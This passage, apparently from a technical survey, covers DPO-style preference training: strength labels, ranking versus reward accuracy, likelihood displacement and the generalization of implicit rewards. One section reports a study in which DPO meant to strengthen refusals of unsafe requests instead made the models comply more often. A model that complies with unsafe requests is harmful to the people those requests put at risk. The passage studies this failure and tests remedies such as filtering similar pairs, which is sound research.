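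UltraRM agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of 512 prompts, so the win rates are rough. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers, rose from 11.7% with DPO to 14.2% with random sampling. In another test, GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences itself, using 5,000 pairs. The policy won 62.2% of the time against DPO, but the Pearson correlation rose only from 0.12 to 0.14. These experiments did not have people compare preferences, so they do not test the claim that people would find this easier than using a scale.

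### Allowing for uncertainty as well as strength

Khorasani and colleagues also allow for the noise level q, which can differ from prompt to prompt. They try two ways of combining it with an offset of τ times the stated strength:

```
advantage-only:   loss = −log σ( margin / q − τ × strength )
whole-residual:   loss = −log σ( ( margin − τ × strength ) / q )
```

For a "much better" pair with a strength of 3 and τ set to 0.5, the offset is 1.5. Each loss has a target implicit reward margin, defined as the margin where σ passes one half. For the advantage-only loss, the target is 3 when q is 2 and 0.75 when q is ½. For the whole-residual loss, it is 1.5 in both cases, but a larger q makes the loss less sensitive to small departures from the target. A third version uses the whole-residual loss and divides each answer's log-ratio by the number of tokens in that answer.

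To estimate q, Khorasani and colleagues train five auxiliary policies, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and measure each policy's margins on the remaining fifth. A small network then learns to predict q from the prompt, as a value between ½ and 2. It gives larger values to prompts where the margins tend to fall short of the offsets. The margins can fall short because annotators found the prompt difficult or because the auxiliary policy learned it badly, and Khorasani and colleagues don't claim to separate the two. Of the 22,756 prompts they used from HelpSteer3, only 12 have the combination of comparisons needed to determine q without using other prompts.

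They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HelpSteer3 and compared its answers with those of the same model after ordinary DPO. Another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, judged the answers.

| Method | Uses strength labels | Win rate on 400 prompts | Win rate on 800 other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with fixed offsets for each strength | Yes | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| ODPO | Yes | 55.5% | 52.8% |
| SimPO | No | 61.0% | 58.9% |
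| Whole-residual | Yes | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Whole-residual per token, q always 1 | Yes | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Whole-residual per token, learned q | Yes | 68.0% | 65.3% |

The 65.3% is the more reliable of the two headline results, because the other comes from the 400 prompts that Khorasani and colleagues had used to choose among versions of the method. Strength labels alone contributed little. Fixed offsets won 54.8% of the time on the 800 prompts, and SimPO, which used no strength labels, did better. The largest gain came from the learned q, but each method had only one training run. The baselines may also be weak, since Khorasani and colleagues did not fully retune them. The β-DPO baseline won less than 9% of the time and produced answers more than twice as long as DPO's.

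The win rates are limited evidence of quality because the judge is a reward model. Skywork-Reward-V2 may reward the same superficial features that policies learn from preference training, and a policy that produces more of them would win without being more useful to people. Length doesn't explain the wins, because the winning policy's answers were about 4% shorter than DPO's. The win rate also counts any lead of more than a millionth of a point as a full win. The average lead was 1.8 points, but that is itself an explicit reward margin, and there is no known way to convert it into a difference in quality.

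The result was more modest when GPT-4.1 judged the policies on AlpacaEval against answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate was 21.6% with the learned q, 17.8% with q fixed at 1, 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. The first three kept the same relative order as in the Skywork results, but SimPO dropped from second place to last.

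## Does a higher implicit reward make the model likelier to write the answer?

A higher implicit reward doesn't necessarily make the model likelier to write the answer, because the reward measures how much more or less likely the answer has become compared with the reference model. An answer can have a high implicit reward even if the policy almost never writes it. The implicit reward margin of a pair can also grow while both answers become less likely.

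Suppose the reference model gives the scattering answer a probability of 0.001 and the sea answer 0.02, and beta is 0.1. DPO could produce any of these three policies:

| Model | Scattering answer (chosen) | Sea answer (rejected) | Implicit reward margin | Likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0 | Sea |
| Policy A | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.41 | Scattering |
| Policy B | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.14 | Sea |
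| Policy C | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.23 | Sea |

Policy C has a larger margin than policy B, although it halves the probability of the chosen answer and policy B doubles it.

### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

All three policies give the chosen answer the higher implicit reward, so they are all correct on this pair by reward accuracy. Only policy A is also correct by ranking accuracy, which compares the probabilities a policy gives the two answers.

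A low DPO loss guarantees good reward accuracy. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, apply a standard result about the logistic loss to prove that

```
best possible reward accuracy − policy's reward accuracy  ≤  √( 2 × excess loss )
```

where the excess loss is the policy's average loss minus the lowest that any predictor could reach. With an excess loss of 0.01, reward accuracy is at most 14 percentage points below the best possible. Wills and colleagues point out that high reward accuracy implies neither that the chosen answer is the likelier of the two nor that its probability has risen.

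Users read answers sampled from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model, so *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* treats ranking accuracy as the more important of the two in practice. The 2024 paper reported that most of the preference-trained models it tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Zephyr 7B DPO and Gemma 7B IT, had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. The figures for one dataset, UltraFeedback, need a different baseline because a model had to put four answers in exactly the right order, which happens by chance once in 24 attempts.

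Most reference models also had low ranking accuracy. Training them to imitate the chosen answers barely raised it, which isn't surprising, because imitation gives a model no information about the rejected answers. DPO also trains on the rejected answers, but it rarely changed the order either. The researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs by the time the validation loss reached its lowest point. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model began to overfit.

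### How low the loss must go

The same paper proves exactly when the order changes. Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer minus its log-probability for the chosen one. The implicit reward margin is then

```
β × ( log π(chosen) − log π(rejected) + c )
```

When the policy finds the two answers equally likely, their log-probabilities cancel and the margin is βc. The policy therefore ranks the pair correctly if and only if

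```
loss ≤ −log σ( β c )
```

Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 20 nats (natural-log units) higher than the chosen answer. The rejected answer is then about 485 million times as likely, though the gap averages only 0.1 nats per token if both answers are 200 tokens long. With a beta of 0.1, the DPO loss on this pair has to fall from 0.693 to 0.127 before the trained model becomes likelier to write the chosen answer.

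| Reference model's lead for the rejected answer, in nats | Implicit reward margin at which the order changes | Loss at that point | Predicted share preferring the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 55% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 73% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 88% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 99.3% |

DPO's gradient initially gives every pair the same weight, even one that the reference model ranks wrongly by 20 nats. By the time that pair's implicit reward margin reaches 2, its weight has fallen by about three-quarters, so training pushes only weakly when the model is about to reverse the order.

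The best policy under DPO's objective can still make the rejected answer likelier than the chosen one, so sometimes training shouldn't change their order. That is true here even if 80% of annotators prefer the chosen answer, because the best margin is then ln 4, which closes only 13.9 nats of the 20-nat gap.

To allow for this, the researchers calculated the ranking accuracy of a perfectly trained policy on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several judgements per pair. Across a range of betas, the median was between 93% and 99%, depending on the model. The actual models scored 40–42%. The ideal figure is probably too high, because the calculation treats the share of raters who preferred an answer as the true share in the whole population. When a handful of raters all agree, it treats agreement across the population as nearly certain.

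### Longer answers are less likely

Answer length also distorts ranking accuracy. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, a long answer usually has a lower probability than a short one, whatever its quality. Chosen answers tend to be longer, which may be why the four models scored below 50% on AlpacaFarm. When the researchers divided each log-probability by the number of tokens, the scores rose to 53–54%.

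This correction has its own problem, because nobody knows how to sample answers according to length-normalized probabilities. The researchers don't recommend either form of ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, because a model could rank pairs perfectly by acting as a good classifier and still write bad answers.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) responded to the finding in *FocalPO* by training less on the pairs a model gets wrong. Their loss multiplies DPO's by p^0.05, where p is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. A pair with a p of 10% loses only about a fifth of its weight in the gradient. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 54.7% with FocalPO and 48.2% with DPO. On Arena-Hard, its win rate was 34.6% with FocalPO and 33.1% with DPO. Giving more weight to the pairs the model gets wrong produced worse results than DPO.

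However, Liu and colleagues use the implicit reward to define a wrong pair, whereas the 2024 paper used the policy's probabilities. Policy B in the sky example gets the pair right by the first definition and wrong by the second. FocalPO's results are therefore evidence about how to weight pairs, but they don't show that ranking accuracy is unimportant or that FocalPO improves it.

### How chosen answers become less likely

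Policy C is an example of likelihood displacement. Its chosen answer became half as likely, but the loss still improved because the rejected answer's probability fell by a larger factor.

Pushing down the rejected answer can even be the easier way to lower the loss, because a log-probability can fall without limit but can't rise above zero. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference model assigns the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. At a beta of 0.1, raising the chosen answer to 0.9 lowers the loss only from 0.69 to 0.65. Reducing the chosen answer from 0.4 to 0.2 while cutting the rejected one to one in a million lowers the loss to 0.29.

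The imbalance is smaller for real answers than in this example. An answer with hundreds of tokens typically has a log-probability far below zero, which leaves plenty of room to raise it. The ceiling at zero therefore can't fully explain why chosen answers become less likely.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look at the KL penalty instead. For each answer, the penalty depends on t log t, where t is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. This function is lowest when t is 1/e, or about 0.37. The full penalty covers all answers, and their probabilities must add up to 1, so a policy can't lower every ratio to 0.37. But Pipano and colleagues prove that DPO's loss also follows from an objective that penalizes only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as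 high a reward, the best policy for that objective gives both the chosen and the rejected answer at most 37% of their probability under the reference model.

The ordinary RLHF solution minimizes the same loss, so the proof shows only that DPO permits displacement. Pipano and colleagues counter displacement by replacing t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest when the ratio t is 1. When they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarize Reddit posts, the change reduced displacement, and the model performed about as well as it did with DPO.

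### Where the probability goes

If both answers become less likely, others must become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), who coined the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it benign when the answers that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

They studied the simplest case, with one prompt and single-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After a round of imitation training, they trained each model with DPO on a single preference pair. They repeated this ten times with different prompts.

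| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Average probability of the chosen token, before training and at its lowest | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
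| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the shift was benign because most of the probability went to other spellings of the chosen word, such as the same word with a space before it. When the two tokens had similar meanings, some of the probability went to words that meant the opposite of the chosen one.

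A language model gives each token a logit, the inner product of the hidden state with that token's weights in the unembedding layer, and converts the logits to probabilities. A DPO step on a single-token pair moves the hidden state towards the chosen token's weights and away from the rejected token's. This also raises the logit of any other token whose weights point in the direction of the chosen token's weights minus the rejected token's.

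Suppose each list contains only two numbers, the first for how affirmative a word is and the second for how mild it is. "No" has (−2, 1), "Never" has (−3, 0) and "Yes" has (2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1), so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in a more affirmative and milder direction.

| Token | Weights | Change in logit per unit step | Probability before | Probability after half a unit |
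|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 53% |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 0) | −3 | 5% | 1% |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +3 | 10% | 46% |

The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.64 because "No" has become more likely relative to "Never". But both words are strongly negative, so subtracting one word's vector from the other's removes most of what they share, and the remaining direction is closer to "Yes" than to "No".

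Real training also changes the unembedding weights, and longer answers have a hidden state for each token. To analyse this case, Razin and colleagues treat the hidden states as numbers that training can adjust freely. They derive a measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

```
CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − H(chosen) · H(chosen)

where H(y) = sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of y
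```

A higher CHES score should mean a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. To test this, the researchers sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. The fall in the chosen answers' log-probability followed the ranking exactly, and in the groups with the lowest scores, the chosen answers became more likely. Earlier researchers had suggested counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other, but that count didn't predict the change.

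*Unintentional Unalignment* attributes displacement to similarity between the answers in a pair. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) emphasizes the squeezing effect, which occurs when training keeps pushing down an answer that is already unlikely. Lowering a token's probability raises the logits of all the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains the most. For example, if three possible next tokens have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, one step that pushes down the third can change these to 81%, 18% and 1%. The second token loses probability even though no part of the loss acts on it directly.

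If the chosen and rejected answers have the same text up to this point, the upward push on the chosen token cancels the squeeze on the logits. Once the answers have diverged, the squeeze remains. Both explanations can be true, since one concerns the direction of the difference between the two answers and the other concerns how strongly training pushes down the rejected answer.

### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

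The single-token pairs are artificial, but Razin and colleagues also found catastrophic displacement in a realistic task. They trained Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety test. Each model generated two answers to every request, and another model classified each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers preferred refusals to other answers and used a reward model to choose between the two when both or neither were refusals.

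After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. The models often refused before DPO, so for more than 70% of requests both answers in the pair were refusals. Training on these pairs resembled training a model to prefer "No" to "Never", and it moved probability from refusals to answers that complied.

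This was a failure even by the standard of the training data, since no pair had marked compliance as better than refusal. But Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently benign there. A request for an explanation has many good answers, so probability that leaves one can easily go to another, whereas the main alternative to refusing an unsafe request is complying.

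### Removing similar pairs

If pairs of similar answers cause the problem, one remedy is to leave them out. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar, as measured by length-adjusted CHES scores, and DPO then raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the refusal rates fell when they kept more. The filter mostly removed pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers, and training on either kind of pair alone lowered the refusal rate.

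Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that filtering throws away useful information. Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings supports this objection, since a difference of one heading was enough to teach a very strong preference.

Their alternative, ComPO, keeps such pairs but doesn't apply DPO's loss to them. It makes small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether each change raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. A change that lowers both probabilities fails this check, even though it may reduce DPO's loss. ComPO then combines the results into an update. Chen and colleagues report that ComPO gets better benchmark results than existing direct methods for several models, including some from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They say only that their measurements of individual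 pairs are consistent with less displacement.

### Adding a likelihood term

A more direct remedy adds a penalty for making the chosen answer unlikely:

```
loss = DPO loss − α × log π(chosen)
```

In the refusal experiment this also prevented the refusal rates from falling, but it raised them less than filtering did.

α is hard to choose. Cho and colleagues show that the force raising the chosen answer's log-probability becomes βσ(−m) + α, where m is the implicit reward margin. With a β of 0.1 and an α of 1, the first term is at most 0.1, so α is at least ten times as large. As the margin grows, the first term shrinks towards zero while α stays the same, so training becomes mostly imitation of the chosen answers. In their two-answer example, the loss behaved much like ordinary DPO when α was 0.1 or less.

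DPOP, another variant, applies a penalty only if the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. Cho and colleagues argue that it can still reach its lowest loss by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected answer with a weighted average of the policy's and the reference model's. With equal weights, this average can't fall below half the reference probability, so at a beta of 0.1, lowering the rejected answer's probability can add at most 0.07 to the margin. Any further improvement has to come from raising the chosen answer's probability. They prove that, for a single pair, the chosen answer keeps at least half its original probability as long as the loss falls at every step.

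### Pushing less on the rejected answer

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a number f between 0 and 1, which weakens the downward push on that answer. Compared with DPO, this makes the chosen answer more likely after one training step only if the two answers' gradients point in similar directions, as they did for 71% of test pairs with Llama 3 8B. For 82% of pairs, a smaller f also slows the growth of the implicit reward margin, so Yang and colleagues recommend an f close to 1.

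With f at 0.95, the perplexity of held-out chosen answers was 4.5, against 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so the typical token had a probability of about 22% instead of 5%. This setting did not improve scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates the models' own answers from 1 to 10. The Llama model scored 6.44, against 6.51 with DPO, and Qwen 2 7B scored 6.88 with both methods. Of the 16 settings that Yang and colleagues tried, seven beat DPO with Llama and three with Qwen. DPO-Shift did better in a separate comparison, but the judge there also rewarded closeness to a reference answer.

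Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, tested several remedies on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, using 5,000 pairs of Anthropic's dialogue data. Their method, Gate-DPO, weakens the updates that lower a rejected answer's probability, but only after the answer's tokens have become unlikely. Cal-DPO adds a fixed target for the implicit rewards, and IPO has a fixed target for the margin between the two answers' implicit rewards.

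| Method | Change in the log-probability margin | Change in chosen answers | Change in unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

The changes are in nats, so DPO made a typical chosen answer less likely by a factor of more than 100,000. DPO-Shift barely helped here. IPO did much better, although Razin and colleagues also observed displacement with IPO in their single-token experiments. Mouiche and Bahi made five or six passes over the data, whereas Yang and colleagues made one, so the table probably shows more severe displacement than a typical run would.

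### Fresh samples from the current policy

These remedies all train on a fixed set of answers, whereas online DPO keeps collecting comparisons of the policy's latest answers. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue for online DPO because DPO's loss can't correct a shift of probability to answers outside its dataset.

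Kim and colleagues also took a single gradient step on one pair, which made the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. When the step used many pairs at once, many chosen answers became less likely. They attribute this to similarities in meaning between answers, which let an update for one answer affect another. This interference probably makes displacement worse, but displacement can happen without it, as it did in the single-token experiments, which had only one pair.

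Sampling answers from the model only once isn't enough to prevent displacement, which was severe in the refusal experiment even though the models had written the answers themselves. Repeated sampling should work better there, because once the policy begins to comply with unsafe requests, compliant answers appear in the new pairs as rejected ones, and DPO can make them less likely. Razin and colleagues did not test this prediction, but Kim and colleagues report that repeated rounds with better samples improved results in their own experiments.

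### Newer and larger models

Researchers were still finding displacement in 2025 and 2026. *InfoPO* (2025) shows the likelihood of chosen answers falling throughout a DPO run on Llama 3 8B. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports the same for preferred programs, even when the model had first learned to imitate them. Mouiche and Bahi extended their tests to two 7-billion-parameter models. *ACPO* (2026) proposes a remedy for models that process images as well as text.

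These language models have at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Evidence from developers' own training recipes is less direct. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), on a family of general-purpose language models, says the developers added a likelihood term to DPO with an α of 0.2 and found it crucial for performance. It doesn't say how far the likelihood of chosen answers fell without the term. The explanations don't depend on a model being small, since larger models also share weights between answers and compute probabilities from logits. But a larger model may represent similar answers more distinctly, so the effect could differ in size.

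### When probabilities predict the quality of what a model writes

Preventing displacement is only worthwhile if it leads to better answers. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* tests a related question, whether ranking accuracy predicts win rate. GPT-4 judged 500 answers from each version of Pythia 2.8B saved during DPO training. Early in training, while the weights were still close to those of the reference model, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, ranking accuracy continued to rise while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling then, so it did not reveal the drop in win rate.

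They then varied the influence of the reference model by multiplying its log-ratio in the DPO loss by a number between 0 and 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate again moved together when the reference model strongly influenced training, and diverged when the policy moved far from it. The researchers suspect that increasing the margin too much damages the writing ability the model gained in its original training, a form of over-optimization. Their experiment used one small model, one dataset and training prompts, so the two measures may diverge at a different point in other settings.

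A higher probability for the chosen answers isn't always desirable either. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, reports that training the model further to imitate answers from Qwen3 32B made it worse. Training it with DPO on the same answers, paired with much worse ones, improved it. As with the weak answers that Geng and colleagues used, the useful information was in the difference between the two answers, and a policy can learn that difference without becoming more likely to write either one.

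## Which reward judges unseen answers better, and why?

Developers mostly need a reward to score answers that annotators have not compared, such as those a policy writes during training. An explicit reward model and a DPO policy's implicit reward can fit the same preference pairs equally well and still rank those new answers differently.

The usual test is reward accuracy on pairs that neither model has seen, where guessing would score 50%. If those pairs differ systematically from the training pairs, for example because they come from another dataset, there is a distribution shift. The explicit reward is usually more accurate under a shift, and the exceptions help explain why.

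### The first systematic comparison

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of reward from three instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The training pairs came from UltraFeedback, Anthropic's dialogue data or Arena. They then tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets, which included summaries and answers to factual questions.

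On familiar data, neither reward was consistently ahead, and the explicit one was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On unfamiliar datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate over 90% of the time, even in cases where the implicit reward had done better on familiar data. The differences were modest, though. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most, apparently relative to the explicit reward.

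Switching datasets changes both the prompts and the answers, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately with Gemma 2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same labelers had judged. To change the answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit reward was more accurate in both tests.

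A further experiment tested whether the difference matters for training. After DPO on UltraFeedback, Gemma 2B generated answers to new prompts, the scores from one of the two rewards determined which answers were labelled better and worse, and DPO continued on those pairs. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.09% to 13.86% with the explicit reward's labels and to 11.13% with the implicit reward's. Both rewards were trained on the same GPT-4 judgements, so training an explicit reward made better use of that data. However, a win rate measures the policy and can change for reasons other than reward accuracy.

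### Rewording the answers and changing the subject

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin and colleagues separate two kinds of shift that Lin and colleagues' datasets mix. In one, the answers keep their meaning but use different words, and in the other, the subject changes, for example from general conversation to programming.

Razin and colleagues trained both rewards from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, three times each. Half of the runs used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and the other half used 1,000 pairs of solutions from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test answers with as little overlap in wording as possible and also translated them into French and Spanish. The researchers read 40 of the paraphrases and found that 39 kept the meaning.

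The table gives average reward accuracy in percent. "Chat" means training on UltraFeedback and "maths" means training on RewardMATH.

| Test pairs | Explicit, chat | Implicit, chat | Explicit, maths | Implicit, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
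| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench, maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on chat, the explicit reward scored more than 10 points higher than the implicit reward on new UltraFeedback pairs. It also scored higher on the paraphrased and translated answers, averaging 66.5% against 60.2%. On maths and code, the implicit reward scored higher, with 72.0% against 62.1%.

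Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards depend more than explicit ones on the particular words in an answer. The chat results support this less clearly than the averages suggest. The explicit reward lost 6.5 points under paraphrasing and the implicit reward lost 6.7, so the gap between them was almost as large on the original wording. Under translation, the explicit reward lost 9 to 11 points and the implicit reward only about 3, although translation should have hurt the implicit reward most if it relied on familiar words.

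They reply to the first point that even ordinary test answers are a kind of rewording, because those answers resemble the training answers in meaning but not in wording. That is plausible, but it means the paraphrased test adds little to the ordinary one.

Training on maths gives much stronger evidence. After training on RewardMATH, both rewards scored 97% on new pairs from that dataset. On the maths pairs from RewardBench, the explicit reward scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%, barely better than guessing. What the implicit reward learned from RewardMATH did not help it judge solutions from another source. It did far better on the same RewardBench pairs after training on chat, scoring 73.7%.

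The implicit reward's advantage on new subjects is also narrower than its average makes it look, because it comes from RewardBench alone. After training on chat, the two rewards tied on RewardMATH. A real advantage in judging mathematics should have appeared in both maths datasets, so the 22-point lead on RewardBench probably has more to do with how its pairs were constructed.

The lead on code is more consistent, since it appeared after both kinds of training. Razin and colleagues do not settle what causes it. One possibility is that the two programs in a pair are nearly the same, which would fit the fact that both rewards scored them close together relative to the spread of scores across the test set. A reward sensitive to individual tokens might then detect a small bug that hardly changes the hidden state for the whole program.

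### Why the studies disagree about familiar data

Lin and colleagues found no difference on familiar data, whereas Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback. The amount of training probably explains part of this disagreement. Razin and colleagues made five passes over only 2,000 pairs, until both rewards ordered more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. Lin and colleagues made one pass for the explicit reward and two for the implicit one, with settings they had tuned on UltraFeedback.

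A model trained for many passes on few pairs can fit the training data by memorizing details, and the implicit reward may be more prone to this than an explicit reward model. This is consistent with the earlier results from Chittepu and colleagues and from Shi and colleagues, in which DPO did worse with fewer pairs.

Razin and colleagues repeated their chat experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with higher and lower learning rates and betas, and the pattern stayed the same. A badly chosen beta is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

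### How one preference pair changes the reward of another answer

To find the cause, Razin and colleagues calculate how a single training step on one pair changes the reward of an answer outside it. They simplify the problem by holding the hidden states fixed, so training can change only the last layer, which is the weights u for the explicit reward model and the unembedding layer for the language model.

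For the explicit reward the result is short:

```
change in r(new)  ≈  η g × h(new) · ( h(chosen) − h(rejected) )
```

Here η is the learning rate, g is the factor σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)), and h is the hidden state after the model has read the prompt and the whole answer. The new answer's reward rises if its hidden state is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected answer's. Its wording affects the change only through that hidden state. Hidden states reflect a good deal of an answer's meaning, so training on a chosen answer can raise the reward of a new answer that shares no words with it.

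The implicit reward adds up a contribution from every token, so its formula compares each token of the new answer with each token of the training answers:

```
change in r̂(new)  ≈  η g β² × ( S(chosen) − S(rejected) )

S(y) = sum, over each token a of the new answer and each token b of y, of
       ρ(a, b) × h(text before a) · h(text before b)

ρ(a, b) =   1 if a and b are the same token, otherwise 0
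          − probability of a in b's place
          − probability of b in a's place
          + overlap of the next-token probabilities in the two places
```

The overlap is the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of the product of the two probabilities. If a and b are the same token, ρ is positive, and the new answer gains when it uses a chosen token in a similar context. If they are different tokens, ρ can be negative. This is most likely when each token would have fitted well in the other's place, as one would expect of synonyms.

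A small example applies both formulas. The prompt asks whether the user is right about something, and the model can reply "yes", "no", "certainly" or "nope". In the preference pair, "yes" is chosen and "no" is rejected. The other two words never appear in training. Suppose the hidden state after each word is two numbers, and the first measures agreement. For simplicity, the hidden state before the word has length 1.

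| Word | Probability | Hidden state after the word | Change in explicit reward (units of ηg) | Change in implicit reward (units of ηgβ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes (chosen) | 40% | (1.0, 0.3) | +2.03 | +0.8 |
| certainly | 30% | (0.9, 0.5) | +1.85 | −0.2 |
| no (rejected) | 20% | (−1.0, 0.2) | −1.98 | −1.2 |
| nope | 10% | (−0.9, 0.4) | −1.76 | −0.2 |

The explicit reward of "certainly" rises nearly as much as that of "yes", and the reward of "nope" falls with that of "no". Under the implicit reward, both unseen words lose a little probability, because "yes" has gained more than "no" has lost and nothing in the update distinguishes agreement from disagreement.

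This happens because the hidden state before a word can't contain the meaning of that word. In the last layer, each word has its own row of weights, and training on this pair changes only the rows for "yes" and "no". The explicit reward model processes the word before scoring the resulting hidden state with weights that all answers share.

### A case where the implicit reward learns nothing general

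Razin and colleagues formalize this in a theorem. It assumes that the hidden states are fixed, that every training answer is a single token, and that both models can order all the training pairs correctly. Training uses gradient descent with a sufficiently small learning rate. The answers in the test pairs are single tokens that never appeared as answers in training, though the prompts may have.

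Under these conditions both models eventually fit the training pairs perfectly, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% throughout training. The example contains the main idea of the proof, which is that a training step on "yes" and "no" changes the rewards of any two unseen words by the same amount, whatever the prompt. The difference between those rewards starts at zero, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, and it stays at zero. Every test pair is therefore a tie, which counts as half correct.

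The explicit reward comes with a guarantee, but a conditional one. Consider all the weight lists u that separate each training pair by at least 1, and take the shortest:

```
u* = the shortest u with  u · ( h(chosen) − h(rejected) ) ≥ 1  for every training pair
```

After enough training, the explicit reward model correctly orders every test pair that u* does, and possibly others. These can be all of the test pairs if the hidden states place agreement and disagreement on opposite sides, but may be only a few if the hidden states are poorly organized.

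The restriction to unseen tokens is important. Razin and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit rewards can generalize well to new prompts if the answers appeared in training. Real answers fall between these extremes, since almost all the tokens in a new 200-token answer occurred somewhere in training. Real training also changes the hidden states, which adds terms that the theorem leaves out. The theorem therefore shows that a weakness exists, but not how large it will be.

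### The paraphrase experiment

To test whether the weakness persists under ordinary training, Razin and colleagues trained all the weights of four small models on statements that a model could agree or disagree with. The four chosen answers expressed agreement, as in "In my view, the answer is yes", and the four rejected answers expressed disagreement, as in "My judgement: never". The researchers combined these answers at random with 80 prompts, then tested the models on 40 other prompts and a few new answers, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

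| Answers | Prompts | Explicit reward accuracy | Implicit reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and new | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

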